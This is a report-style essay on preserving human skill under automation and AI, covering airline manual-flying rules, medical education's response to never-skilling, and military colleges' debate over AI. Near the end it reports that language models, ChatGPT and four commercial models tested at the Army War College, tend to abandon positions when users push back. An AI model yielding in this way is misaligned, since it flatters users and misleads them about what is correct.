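US law requires airline pilots to practise flying without reliable airspeed readings, as the crew of Air France 447 had to do. But regulators let airlines and captains decide how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. The law and the advice on manual flying concern conventional automation. Regulators have only begun to consider what skills pilots will need when they work with AI.

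### What the law makes pilots practise

The main US rule, 14 CFR 121.423, dates from 2013 and appears in eCFR's *Pilots*, a page of the government's online code of regulations. Two related rules cover the proficiency check, a periodic test with an examiner (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix F to Part 121*), and recent landings (eCFR's *Pilot qualification*).

| What pilots must do | How often | Where |
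|---|---|---|
| Fly by hand in slow flight, with unreliable airspeed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals | Every 24 months | Simulator |
| Recover from a full stall and from an upset (an unintended extreme of pitch, bank or speed) | Every 24 months | Simulator |
| Recover from a bounced landing | Every 36 months | Simulator |
| Fly an instrument approach by hand with one engine failed | At each proficiency check | Aircraft or simulator |
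| Make three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft | Every 90 days | Aircraft or simulator |

These exercises take up little training time. According to the eCFR, airlines must add 30 minutes to pilots' programmed recurrent training for everything in the first three rows. Jet pilots must otherwise receive at least 24 hours of ground instruction, and the rules set no minimum for time at the controls.

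The requirement to fly departures and arrivals by hand is also weaker than it sounds. Under the FAA's definition, a pilot who physically controls pitch, roll, yaw or thrust is flying manually, even if some automation is still on. The rule does not require pilots to switch off the flight director or the navigation computer, so they could meet it without practising what NASA's volunteers found hardest, which was keeping track of their position without the computer. Examiners may test how pilots handle a failure of navigation equipment, but they choose which failures to include.

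The 90-day rule requires recent landings but doesn't test whether a pilot can fly a whole descent by hand. Relief pilots on long-haul flights get few landings, and Flying Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes renewing their landing record in a simulator as a routine chore. Pilots who miss the 90-day limit must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with an engine failure.

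The European Union's aircrew regulation has a similar 90-day rule, which pilots can also satisfy in a simulator. Its annual licence check includes an instrument approach flown by hand with one engine out. For hand flying on ordinary flights, IATA refers airlines to two safety bulletins from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), one from 2013 on manual flight and one from 2015 on automation policy. Both contain recommendations, not binding rules.

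### The FAA's advice on hand flying

The most detailed US advice is in the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that airlines don't have to follow. In it, the FAA holds each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually, for an entire flight if necessary. It asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. It also advises that pilots practise with different combinations of autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director, including with all three off.

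The captain decides when manual flying is safe, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, the crew's experience and condition, and any faults in the aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket policies such as never flying manually at night. It also asks airlines to give long-haul relief pilots regular time at the controls. The 90-day rule does not guarantee this, because pilots can meet it in a simulator.

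The circular criticises how airlines test manual flying. Many of the exercises that pilots must fly by hand are "well-known and repetitive", so they may not reveal a pilot's underlying skill. The FAA's example is an approach on one engine, which is the only approach that its own proficiency check explicitly requires pilots to fly by hand. Ebbatson found that some pilots flew weakly just after passing a licence check, which supports this criticism.

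The FAA recommends adding unexpected events. For example, an examiner could ask for a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. In another exercise, the trim system runs away and cannot be fixed. The pilot should have to take over, diagnose the fault and continue to a landing, because stopping once the aircraft is stable would leave most of the task untested. Accident and incident reports link manual flying errors in abnormal situations to weak cognitive skills, so a test of steering alone would miss much of the problem.

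The FAA advises airlines to teach pilots to check automated systems for gross errors, because such systems are usually right but sometimes wrong. It cites a sample of reports in which pilots failed to notice 44% of errors in entering data or using the systems. It also advises airlines to specify how far an aircraft can stray before a pilot must speak up or take over from the automation or the other pilot. Agreeing on a limit in advance should make it easier to act in time, since the pilot doesn't have to decide in the moment whether the deviation is serious enough.

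### Why the FAA set no number of hours

The FAA accepts that pilots with limited practice may not be ready to take over. But it advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence". It had already given the same warning in a 2017 safety alert, according to *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017).

The circular doesn't explain the warning further, but there are good reasons for it. The simulator studies that linked recent practice to more accurate flying did not assign pilots to different amounts of practice, so they can't show how much is enough. Hours are also a poor measure of practice, because a pilot probably learns less from holding a steady course for an hour than from flying a few difficult approaches.

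A quota could also create risks. A pilot short of hours at the end of the month might fly by hand in heavy traffic or when tired, instead of judging each flight on its merits, as the FAA advises. Long-haul pilots would find a quota especially hard to meet.

The FAA does set numbers elsewhere. The 90-day rule is a quota of takeoffs and landings rather than hours. An airline could likewise set a quota of approaches flown by hand, which would avoid rewarding easy hours in the cruise, although it would still have to guess the right number. The 24-month interval for practising with unreliable airspeed readings looks long given how quickly unpractised skills fade in experiments.

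If the rules don't require a specific amount of manual flying, an airline can adopt a policy that encourages it, and its pilots may still fly exactly as before.

### IATA's model policy and lessons

IATA's 2026 white paper offers airlines more practical help. IATA estimates that automation is on for 90% to 95% of flying time and reports that it sometimes stays on even during recurrent training. If so, some pilots are missing manual flying practice in the sessions that should make up for the lack of it on ordinary flights.

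Pilots cannot fly by hand everywhere. Rules often require automation or guidance systems in high-altitude airspace where controllers separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet vertically, and on departures, arrivals and approaches that demand very precise navigation. Pilots therefore fly by hand mostly during takeoff and landing, and sometimes during part of the climb or approach. This makes it hard on a normal flight to practise manual flying at high altitude, where the Air France 447 crew needed it.

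Airlines' policies vary widely, from using full automation at all times to encouraging manual flying when the workload is low. IATA's sample policy treats a pilot's need for practice as a legitimate reason to fly by hand. The crew weigh that need, including their recent experience, against the aircraft's operating limits and the threats on that flight. They should reconsider if safety margins might shrink. Under the policy, both pilots should also avoid other tasks where possible when a deviation would be hardest to correct in time, such as during a turn or within 1,000 feet of levelling off. The policy sets no minimum amount of manual flying.

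IATA also outlines a course for pilots who already hold a rating on their aircraft. It begins with ground instruction, followed by simulator sessions with increasingly complex situations. In some sessions, an instructor takes one of the pilots' seats and deliberately makes mistakes, which IATA wants to be "realistic and not gross errors". In one example, the instructor overcorrects the flight path during a collision-avoidance exercise. The trainee must notice the error, step in and return the aircraft to a safe state. At the end, an examiner tests the trainee without helping.

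This exercise is close to the test that people who oversee AI need, because the error is plausible and the trainee has to find it. But it mainly tests whether pilots will challenge a colleague, and they may respond differently to a computer. The course also includes automation failures and unexpected mode changes. An instructor could combine the two by having the automation follow a plausible but wrong instruction. IATA gives no results showing whether pilots who take the course catch more errors on later flights.

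### How much pilots fly by hand

Pilots' reports of how much they practise are an unreliable guide to their skill. Werfelman describes a study in which 30 pilots flew five basic manoeuvres in a simulator on raw data, without automatic thrust, a flight director or a map. About 75% said they often practised such skills, but their average grades fell significantly below the FAA's standard for airline pilots. The pilots may have overstated how much they practised, or their practice may have been too easy. Almost none of NASA's volunteers reported practising on raw data.

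The FAA's 2022 circular refers to operational data showing that pilots fly manually for only a small part of the time, usually just takeoff and landing. IATA's description four years later is very similar. This gives no sign that the circular led to much more hand flying, but the comparison is crude because the FAA gave no percentage, IATA does not explain how it arrived at its 90% to 95%, and neither provides figures from before and after the advice.

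Airlines could check whether a policy change leads their pilots to fly manually more, because flight recorders can show when a pilot disconnects the autopilot. An airline could compare how far from the runway its pilots took over in the year before the change and the year after. It would also need to record whether the flight director and automatic thrust were on, since these affect how much practice a pilot gets from flying manually. The FAA already recommends using routine flight data to check whether policies on manual flying work.

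### The FAA's framework for AI and other automation

In September 2025, the FAA published guiding principles for highly automated aircraft, including those that use AI. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies each task by what the automation does and what the pilot still has to do.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
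|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, in some conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

Overruling a system in flight matters most in the supervised category, where the pilot must recognise unwanted behaviour and correct it or take over. But the alternative category may threaten skill more, because the pilot doesn't have to watch the automation while it works, yet must do the task in conditions it cannot handle. Bainbridge warned about this arrangement. With autonomous systems, the pilot cannot take over the task, so the designer must make sure the system responds correctly to every situation it might encounter.

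The FAA acknowledges that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to work without it. It expects manufacturers to consider the loss of physical and cognitive skills when they design a system. It also calls for ways to assess whether pilots can monitor automation and intervene, but its framework is a first step towards criteria for this and sets no standard for overruling AI. The FAA says it currently has no method for deciding which knowledge and skills pilots may no longer need.

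That gap may soon matter for takeoff, one of the few phases that pilots still fly by hand. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* that the FAA has proposed conditions for approving an automated takeoff system, which the manufacturer Embraer promotes as the first on a commercial passenger jet. The proposal covers the runway distance the aircraft needs, allowing for variation in the speed at which the nose lifts. If airlines adopt the system, the FAA will have to decide whether automated takeoffs count towards the three that pilots must make every 90 days, because the current rule does not specify that they must be manual.

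In its framework, the FAA cites EASA's AI roadmap as one of several proposals for grading how far a system automates a task. The roadmap is a plan for future regulation and does not set a standard that pilots must meet.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Europe's regulators have also considered whether better automation could replace one of the two pilots for part of a flight or all of it. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way.

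In November 2022, EASA asked ICAO to develop standards for such flights. Niles, in *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder*, points out that the FAA published its circular on manual skills the same day. The two agencies' positions differ less than they appear to, because EASA asked for an equal or higher level of safety, and the FAA's circular does not oppose automation.

In January 2025, EASA moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). That June it published research concluding that, with current cockpits, one pilot could not be shown to be as safe as two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" first. This cockpit would need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic backups,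 according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the loss of cross-checking between pilots among the problems with single-pilot operations, along with fatigue, drowsiness and the risk that the only pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated. Cross-checking matters for overruling automation because a second person may notice what the first has missed. Two pilots do not guarantee this, as both Air France 447 and Asiana 214 showed, but a lone pilot would have nobody to question a mistaken decision to trust the system. That pilot would therefore need stronger skills than either member of a crew does now. The safeguards EASA describes include decision aids, but the pilot would also have to overrule an aid that gave wrong advice.

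### What pilots and manufacturers want

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, strongly opposed single-pilot airliners, while observers expected Airbus to continue its research, according to AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025). The union and Airbus both have a financial interest, since smaller crews would reduce jobs for pilots and give manufacturers a selling point. EASA's finding on safety supports the union's position regardless of the union's motives.

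Some pilots worry about automation for reasons other than crew size. In October 2026, Alex Fiorini told a business-aviation safety event that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*.

Manufacturers of today's aircraft also expect pilots to overrule automation. In guidance that IATA reproduces, Boeing tells crews to take positive control if the aircraft does not perform as expected, and to look for confirming information when its indications seem wrong. Airbus tells the pilot flying to switch to simpler automation or manual control if the aircraft leaves its intended path and there is no time to work out why. The other pilot should challenge those actions and take over if necessary.

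Airbus's advice is useful because a pilot can act on it before diagnosing the fault. But it depends on the pilot being able to fly well by hand immediately, perhaps after months of doing so only near the runway. Boeing likewise says it designs its cockpits on the assumption that pilots will respond correctly to alerts and think critically. Airlines have to provide the practice that maintains these skills.

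## How medical schools and residencies are responding

Most US medical schools now teach students about AI, but it is much less clear what they expect students to be able to do without it. Pilots train mainly for failures of conventional automation, whereas medical educators are responding to AI, especially the language models that students already use on their own.

### What schools teach about AI

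The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025) reports that 77% of responding schools covered AI in 2024 (140 of 182), up from 53% in 2023 (88 of 166). The share that covered it in required courses rose from 37% to 59%. A school with one lecture on AI counts the same as one with a full course. The newer figures describe the 2023–24 academic year, so teaching has probably changed since.

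The table shows which topics schools included in required courses. For each topic, more than half of the schools gave no answer, and the percentages exclude them.

| Topic in required courses | Schools | Share of schools that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Basic AI concepts | 60 | 73% |
| Social, ethical and legal aspects | 57 | 70% |
| AI in patient care | 41 | 54% |
| AI as an aid to learning | 33 | 44% |
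| Processing and evaluating data | 31 | 39% |
| Research and development of medical AI | 23 | 30% |

Teaching about AI in patient care may include practice in judging its output, but the survey has no separate count of this. The survey also covered only AI, so it can't show how much schools teach students to reason without it. Much of the rest of a medical degree is meant to develop that skill, but students can now use a chatbot to do a lot of the work.

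Only 47% of schools had a policy on appropriate use of AI, and 30% gave students secure access to an AI agent. As a result, many students were probably choosing their own tools and making up their own rules.

The AAMC's survey did not count hours. In Spain, *AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education* found that AI courses carried 3 to 6 of the 360 credits in a medical degree, or 1.17% on average. Each credit represents 25 to 30 hours of student work, including private study, so each course takes 75 to 180 hours. Nearly all were electives. The University of Jaén had the only compulsory course, and the University of Córdoba had a core course.

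Proposals for new curricula also concentrate on knowledge of AI. *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, a 2026 review, found that most studies emphasised AI literacy, such as knowing how the systems work. Students are meant to learn to interpret an AI's output, recognise its limits and use it in their own reasoning. Another review, *What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), calls the recommendations for medical students fragmented.

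It is unclear how well this teaching works. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in U.S. Healthcare Professional Degree Programs* looked at ten health professions and found everything from mandatory AI teaching to none. Few of the studies it covers measured higher-level outcomes, such as whether people work differently afterwards. AI literacy alone may not be enough. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still did worse when a model gave them flawed advice.

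### What professional bodies ask for

In November 2025, the American Medical Association adopted a policy to expand AI training for students, residents and practising doctors. Under the policy, the AMA will develop model learning objectives and teaching toolkits. Henry (2025), in *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*, describes the purpose as helping doctors benefit from AI tools while making sure people design and use them responsibly.

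The AAMC has written national AI competencies for everyone from first-year students to practising doctors. The project's aims, set out in *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, are for doctors to understand AI's core concepts and its ethical, legal and professional implications, and to be able to use, evaluate and collaborate on AI tools. The aims do not mention working without AI. The AAMC has since published the competencies as *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, which it describes as a framework for safe, effective and responsible use of AI.

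The AAMC wants to encourage consistent expectations across schools but is not imposing a requirement. A school could meet all the project's stated aims without checking whether its students can reach a diagnosis alone.

Graham McMahon heads ACCME, the US body that accredits continuing education for doctors. ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026) summarises an article in which McMahon warns that fluent AI answers can create an "illusion of explanatory depth", where people think they understand something better than they do. Doctors who accept such answers uncritically may lose expertise. The journal article gives McMahon's opinion and does not set a rule for accredited courses.

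Any supervised exam without a chatbot tests some unaided ability, but picking the right diagnosis from a list is easier than producing one from a patient's story. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) recommend that exams balance the two tasks and assess trainees' reasoning as well as their conclusions.

### Three routes to never-skilling

Rachael Bedard, a physician who teaches students and residents, writes that she is confident about what doctors do but less confident about keeping up with the facts, in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026). AI can supply those facts to someone who already knows how to use them, but trainees may use it in place of a skill they haven't yet acquired.

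*AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* by Ke, Liu and colleagues, sets out three ways this could happen, which Cottingham summarises. The most direct is that trainees don't acquire the skill because the AI supplies answers they would otherwise have to work out. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a resident planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the resident reads the images, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If an AI immediately classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, the resident may become good at checking plans without learning to make one.

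Trainees may also fail to learn when to trust an AI and when to check its answer, which Ke and colleagues call a calibration deficit. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. One reason for this problem is that trainees who can't produce their own answer have little to compare the AI's with.

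The last route is "metacognitive erosion", in which trainees become worse at monitoring their own reasoning and recognising when they are unsure. A resident who doesn't feel unsure has no reason to call a supervisor. The Turkish pupils who did worse after practising with a chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, which suggests that people can miss gaps in their own learning.

The result may be what Ke and colleagues call false proficiency, where a trainee performs well only because of the AI. Oakley (2026), in *Never-Skilling*, considers this more insidious than ordinary deskilling because such trainees can look competent until they have to work without the AI. This is especially dangerous in residency, where supervisors grant independence based on the work they see. If an AI writes most of a resident's notes and treatment plans, a supervisor could let the resident work alone too early.

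The framework is plausible, but nobody has shown that AI causes never-skilling in doctors. Gustavo Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, calls never-skilling "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon" in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*. The best support comes from randomised trials with school pupils and programmers, who were learning narrower skills over much shorter periods. The IC² Institute (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin is setting up an AI Learning Lab with Dell Medical School to study more directly how AI affects clinical reasoning.

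### Reasoning alone before working with AI

Ke and colleagues propose training in phases. Students must first show that they can reason independently. They then use AI and practice finding and correcting its errors, including some planted by teachers. Finally, they learn to work with AI on real problems and decide when to rely on it and when to use their own judgment. Oakley compares this to pilots proving that they can fly by hand before they trust the autopilot.

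In exercises with planted errors, students who know that every answer contains a mistake will learn to look for one but not to recognise a sound answer. Teachers should therefore mix right and wrong answers, make the wrong ones plausible, and mark students down for rejecting good advice as well as for accepting bad advice.

Access to AI is also better phased in by skill than by school year. A resident may be ready to use AI for reading chest X-rays but not for choosing a cancer treatment. Residency programmes already grant independence task by task, so they could grant access to AI the same way. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests something similar in AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*. He wants trainees to learn to write a patient note before software writes notes for them, and to list possible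 diagnoses before an AI shows them its list. Schools would test what students can do without AI, then gradually let them use it.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to clinical AI until they have basic competence, then monitor their skills over time. *Tool or Teammate?* (Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls for protected practice without AI and argues that accountability, rather than AI's capabilities, should govern how AI enters training.

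Restrictions on AI use are hard to enforce. Shen and Tamkin could not stop some of their pilot participants from using AI, and medical students can open a chatbot on their phones. Planned, supervised exercises without AI are therefore likely to work better than a general ban during the early years of training.

### Which tasks trainees should still struggle with

In a May 2026 *JAMA* article subtitled "No Struggle, No Mastery", Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Daniel West argue that doctors become experts through struggle. According to *No Struggle, No Doctor* (2026), an online summary, they point out that AI has moved beyond paperwork and now interprets findings, proposes diagnoses and suggests treatments. If trainees let AI do that thinking, they may finish training with much less judgment than their predecessors.

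This is an argument rather than a study, and it doesn't mean that every hard task is worth keeping, since residents also struggle with forms and long hours. Kimberly Lomis, who leads work on medical education at the American Medical Association, told Garvey that educators should ask whether each task AI might remove teaches anything. If so, they should look for another way to teach the same thing. Handing the other tasks to AI could give residents more time to learn or rest. Lomis says very few of the residents she speaks to use AI to get a quick answer, and most use it for administrative tasks or to test their ideas. Her account is based on conversations, though, and residents may be reluctant to admit to shortcuts.

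Patient notes show why the choice can be difficult. They take a lot of time to write, which makes them an obvious job for software. But Wachter recalls that typing a note sometimes made him realize he had forgotten to ask the patient something. A resident who only reads the software's note may not get that reminder. As a compromise, residents could write their own notes for new or puzzling patients and use the software for routine follow-up.

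Wachter would drop some memorisation to make room for new skills. He doubts that students still need to know how ten seizure drugs work or the Krebs cycle, the reactions cells use to release energy. He thinks students must remain expert in diagnosis, "at least for now". This distinction is sensible because a doctor can look up how a drug works but has to notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit before thinking to question it. At the AAMC's annual meeting in November 2026, Wachter and two other speakers urged schools to change quickly and focus on physicians' distinctively human skills, according to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026).

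El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule practice sessions without digital aids, and to accept some inefficiency and risk because trainees learn from difficulty. Patients should not have to bear that risk, and they don't if trainees practice on simulated patients or past cases, or if a supervisor checks the trainee's plan before anyone acts on it.

### Supervising a resident who has used AI

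Residents already use AI on the wards, so supervisors need a way to find out what the residents themselves understand. Abdulnour and colleagues offer a method called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation). Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a presentation for clinical teachers, lists the questions for each step and notes that supervisors can start using it without new technology.

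In one invented case, a resident sees a woman who gave birth five weeks ago and has become short of breath. Both her ankles are swollen, and her breathing is worse when she lies flat. The resident asks a chatbot what could cause breathlessness and a fast pulse five weeks after childbirth. The chatbot suggests a blood clot in the lungs, cites a paper and recommends a scan. The resident brings this plan to the supervisor.

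- **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks what the resident suspected before using the chatbot, and what exactly the resident typed. The resident had wondered about the woman's heart, but had left her ankles and her trouble lying flat out of the question.
- **Evidence.** The supervisor asks for findings that support a clot and findings that don't. Recent childbirth and a fast pulse support it. Swelling in both ankles and breathlessness when lying flat point more towards heart failure. The resident then opens the cited paper for the first time. It confirms that clots are more common after childbirth but doesn't explain how to tell one from heart failure.
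- **Feedback.** The resident works out where the two lines of reasoning parted. The chatbot's confident answer had displaced a sound suspicion about the heart. But it was right that a clot was possible and dangerous, so the resident shouldn't dismiss that either.
- **Teaching.** The supervisor explains that the heart muscle can weaken late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. They arrange an ultrasound of the heart as well as tests for a clot. The supervisor also points out that a chatbot can't take account of findings that nobody gives it.
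- **AI recommendation.** Next time, the resident should write down possible diagnoses first, then give the chatbot all the findings and ask what the list is missing.

If the supervisor had only asked whether the plan was reasonable, the resident's mistake might have gone unnoticed, because a scan for a clot was a defensible choice. The same questions are also useful when the AI is right. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the review by Abdulnour and colleagues, counts ignoring correct advice as a failure and reports that combining human and AI reasoning improves performance when clinicians have strong skills of their own.

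The method depends on residents telling their supervisors that they have used AI. Ochsner's presentation warns that residents will use it "badly — and privately" if supervisors don't openly demonstrate how to use it. The method also depends on supervisors knowing enough medicine to catch the AI's mistakes. A supervisor who had never heard of heart failure after childbirth might also have accepted the chatbot's answer. El Tarhouny and Farghaly add that trainees often know more about the technology than their supervisors do. This may be changing. AACOM's *Strategic Overview & Phases of AI in OME* describes a 2025 survey of 715 teachers at US osteopathic medical schools, in which more than six in ten used AI at least weekly, though frequent use doesn't show that they can supervise someone else's use of it.

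DEFT-AI has spread quickly. AAAAI (2026), the American society of allergists, recommends it to doctors who train specialists, and teachers can also learn it from UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. Its popularity suggests that teachers find it practical. To learn whether it works, researchers would have to test whether residents taught this way catch more errors unprompted than residents under ordinary supervision.

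### Training for places without AI

Some doctors will have to work where AI is unavailable, unreliable or restricted. Verdonk (2026), of the French Armed Forces Biomedical Research Institute, raises this problem in *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, with examples that include military operations, disaster relief and remote practice. Doctors in these settings are also under stress, which strains their thinking when they can't get help from AI. If they trained with AI throughout, they may have weaker skills to begin with.

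Military doctors who may lose a data link need to be able to treat casualties without AI, however they trained and whether or not AI causes deskilling. Verdonk's evidence for the further claim that training with AI makes people worse at working without it is weaker, and Verdonk calls it preliminary. It includes a study in which people who had written essays with AI showed less connectivity between brain regions when they later wrote without it, and remembered less of what they had written. Writing an essay is also very different from treating a casualty.

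In a letter, Verdonk recommends exercises in which teachers withdraw the AI, along with defined thresholds of unaided proficiency. Verdonk does not specify the thresholds, so medical educators would have to set them for each specialty. Verdonk also describes a minimum amount of unaided practice as standard in aviation, which is true of simulator training but not of ordinary flights.

Withdrawal exercises would prepare doctors only for outages, so schools would still need exercises with planted errors.

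### Schools that introduce AI early

The University of Cincinnati College of Medicine has taken a different approach from the one Ke and colleagues recommend. According to Cottingham, Laurah Turner's team built the basis of its first AI tool, for teaching clinical skills, in one weekend and finished the tool by the autumn of 2022. Students now do exercises with AI throughout their degree, from first-year science classes to clerkships (placements with patients in the later years). They also help design the tools and test them before the college uses them in courses. The team introduces a tool when it is about 80% certain the tool is ready, then watches how students use it.

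One of these tools came about because teachers were upset that students were cheating by submitting text from ChatGPT for assignments that asked them to reflect on their experiences. Turner adapted an existing AI coach to lead students through reflection, rather than banning AI. In July 2026, she was still reviewing the results.

Turner believes AI erodes skills when it replaces mental effort and may build them when it demands effort. She calls the evidence from her own college anecdotal. Watching how students use a tool can show whether they engage with it, but not whether it improves their reasoning when they work without it. Cincinnati could find out by randomly assigning some students to get the tool a term later than others, then testing everyone without AI before the second group starts using it.

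Other schools mix practice with AI and practice without it:

- At George Washington University, students can take an elective on AI in healthcare, according to AAMC's *Medical schools move from worrying about AI to teaching it*. Rohini Ganjoo, who teaches biomedical laboratory sciences there, sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed.
- At the University of Virginia, students use AI to diagnose fictitious patients and plan their treatment. This is safe for patients, but students probably learn more if they commit to a plan of their own first.
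- At the University of Missouri, Fares Alahdab served on a committee that reworked the curriculum to include AI while preserving critical thinking. In one type of exercise, students sort an AI's output into what is accurate and what it made up.
- At the University of Georgia, Youngjin Cho has written guidance that students should use their brains first and check AI second. They should also learn to critique its output and reflect on whether it helped them learn.

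AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* is the source of the examples from Missouri and Georgia and of Ganjoo's closed laptops. These are reasonable teaching practices, but the examples don't show how much students gain from them.

Some educators expect AI to make doctors more skilled. Oettl and colleagues worry about never-skilling but argue that most current medical AI supports doctors instead of replacing them. Turner told a conference of lung specialists that trainees see many patients but often get too little timely, high-quality feedback, and that AI could help provide it (*Keynote Examines How to Leverage Artificial Intelligence to Augment Professional Education*, ATS Conference News, 2026). Wachter usually has no time to watch students interview patients, so he judges their interviewing skills mainly by how they present the case afterwards. He suggests that, with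 the patient's permission, an AI could listen to a recording of the interview and give the student feedback.

Andy Qiao, a fourth-year student at New York University, used AI to practise interviewing psychiatric patients before meeting real ones, and found this made him less anxious. When an AI plays the patient, the student still does the interview, so the risk of never learning the skill is much lower than when an AI supplies the diagnosis.

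The two camps therefore disagree less than their timetables suggest. Nan Liu, who wants students to reason alone first, also values AI for giving them more cases and instant feedback. Turner's coach prompts students to think instead of handing them text. Both camps would let first-year students practise with a simulated patient. They differ mainly on when students should start using AI as a clinical tool. Waiting seems wiser, because a delay of a year or two does students little harm and a missing skill could be hard to detect later.

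Schools only partly control when students start using AI. In Cole and colleagues' survey, more than nine in ten first-year students already used it for their studies. One student told Wachter of a plan to avoid AI by becoming an "AI vegan", but Wachter argues that schools cannot depend on students' restraint. A school that keeps AI out of its courses until the third year would still have to test students without it to learn whether they had waited.

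## How military education is responding

Medical educators mostly disagree about when students should start using AI, while the dispute in US military colleges is over whether officers who learned their profession before chatbots existed need protecting from them at all. James Lacey, who holds a chair in war studies at Marine Corps University, has argued about this in public with Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University who used to teach at the Army War College.

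### Lacey's case for AI throughout

In *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom*, Lacey (2025) describes a year in which he let his students use AI without limits. One team produced a 6,000-word essay on the Philadelphia campaign of 1777 almost entirely with AI. Another student had AI read Lacey's published work and predict his questions for the oral exam, and the predictions included all four questions he asked. Lacey decided to stop assessing writing. He planned to split seminars of 15 or 16 students into groups of seven or eight and judge students by talking with them. They would still write with AI, but would hand in their prompts so that he could follow their thinking.

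After Woessner criticised this approach, Lacey replied in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). His best argument is that war college students are around 40 or older and have worked without AI for almost their entire careers. They can already read and write, and they know that AI makes things up. He also argues that critical thinking means questioning assumptions, which requires a lot of knowledge, and that AI helps officers gain this knowledge faster. After about four hours of AI instruction, his students were using it to summarise readings, challenge their own conclusions after class and imitate Henry Kissinger in negotiation exercises.

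Long experience protects officers from some kinds of never-skilling, since someone who has written orders for 15 years has already learned to write. But officers go to a war college to learn something new, such as national strategy. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were also experienced, yet they learned less about an unfamiliar library when they had AI. The protection from experience will also weaken as officers who used chatbots at school move up the ranks, and it is weaker in courses for junior leaders.

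People who know that AI makes mistakes can still fail to catch them, as the trial of AI-trained doctors showed. Lacey quotes his students as evidence that AI sharpens thinking, including one who called it a "cognitive multiplier". They may be right, but learners can misjudge their own progress, and Lacey reports no test of his students' reasoning without AI.

Lacey also proposes that AI systems teach the basics of every course for two hours a day, several days a week. Students would move on only after showing basic proficiency, and spend the rest of the day on wargames, case studies and research. He cites a Harvard study in which, by his account, physics students with AI tutors took half the time and retained twice as much. That result is far more favourable than the modest average gain in the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled. Lacey doesn't specify whether students would take the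 proficiency tests without AI, which would largely determine whether the plan preserved unaided skill.

### Woessner's case for protecting the fundamentals

In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025) also wants officers to use AI, but he argues that he and Lacey get good results from it only because they have decades of knowledge. He noticed that students at the Army War College readily questioned their classmates but showed "a strange type of deference" to AI on controversial issues. The AI rarely gave a definite answer, but how it framed a debate steered students towards one side. Woessner doesn't count how often this happened, so this is one teacher's impression. It is plausible, since medical students in one trial became more confident when they read an AI's explanation, even a misleading one.

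Woessner worries that students will not notice when a chatbot misleads them, and gives an example from his own use. He asked ChatGPT whether a country must obey the Geneva Convention when its enemy has completely abandoned it, and ChatGPT answered yes. After Woessner pointed to articles that he thought required reciprocity, it eventually answered that gross violations affect the other side's obligations.

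It is unclear whether this example shows an expert correcting a machine, as Woessner presents it. He acknowledges that some legal scholars hold ChatGPT's original position. The conversation was about the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945, and the Geneva Convention that protects civilians dates from 1949. ChatGPT's concession doesn't settle who was right, because language models often give way when challenged. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that when faculty at the college questioned four commercial models in early 2026, all four tended to yield rather than defend a position. An officer who argues with a chatbot until it agrees may have corrected an error or led it to abandon a correct answer.

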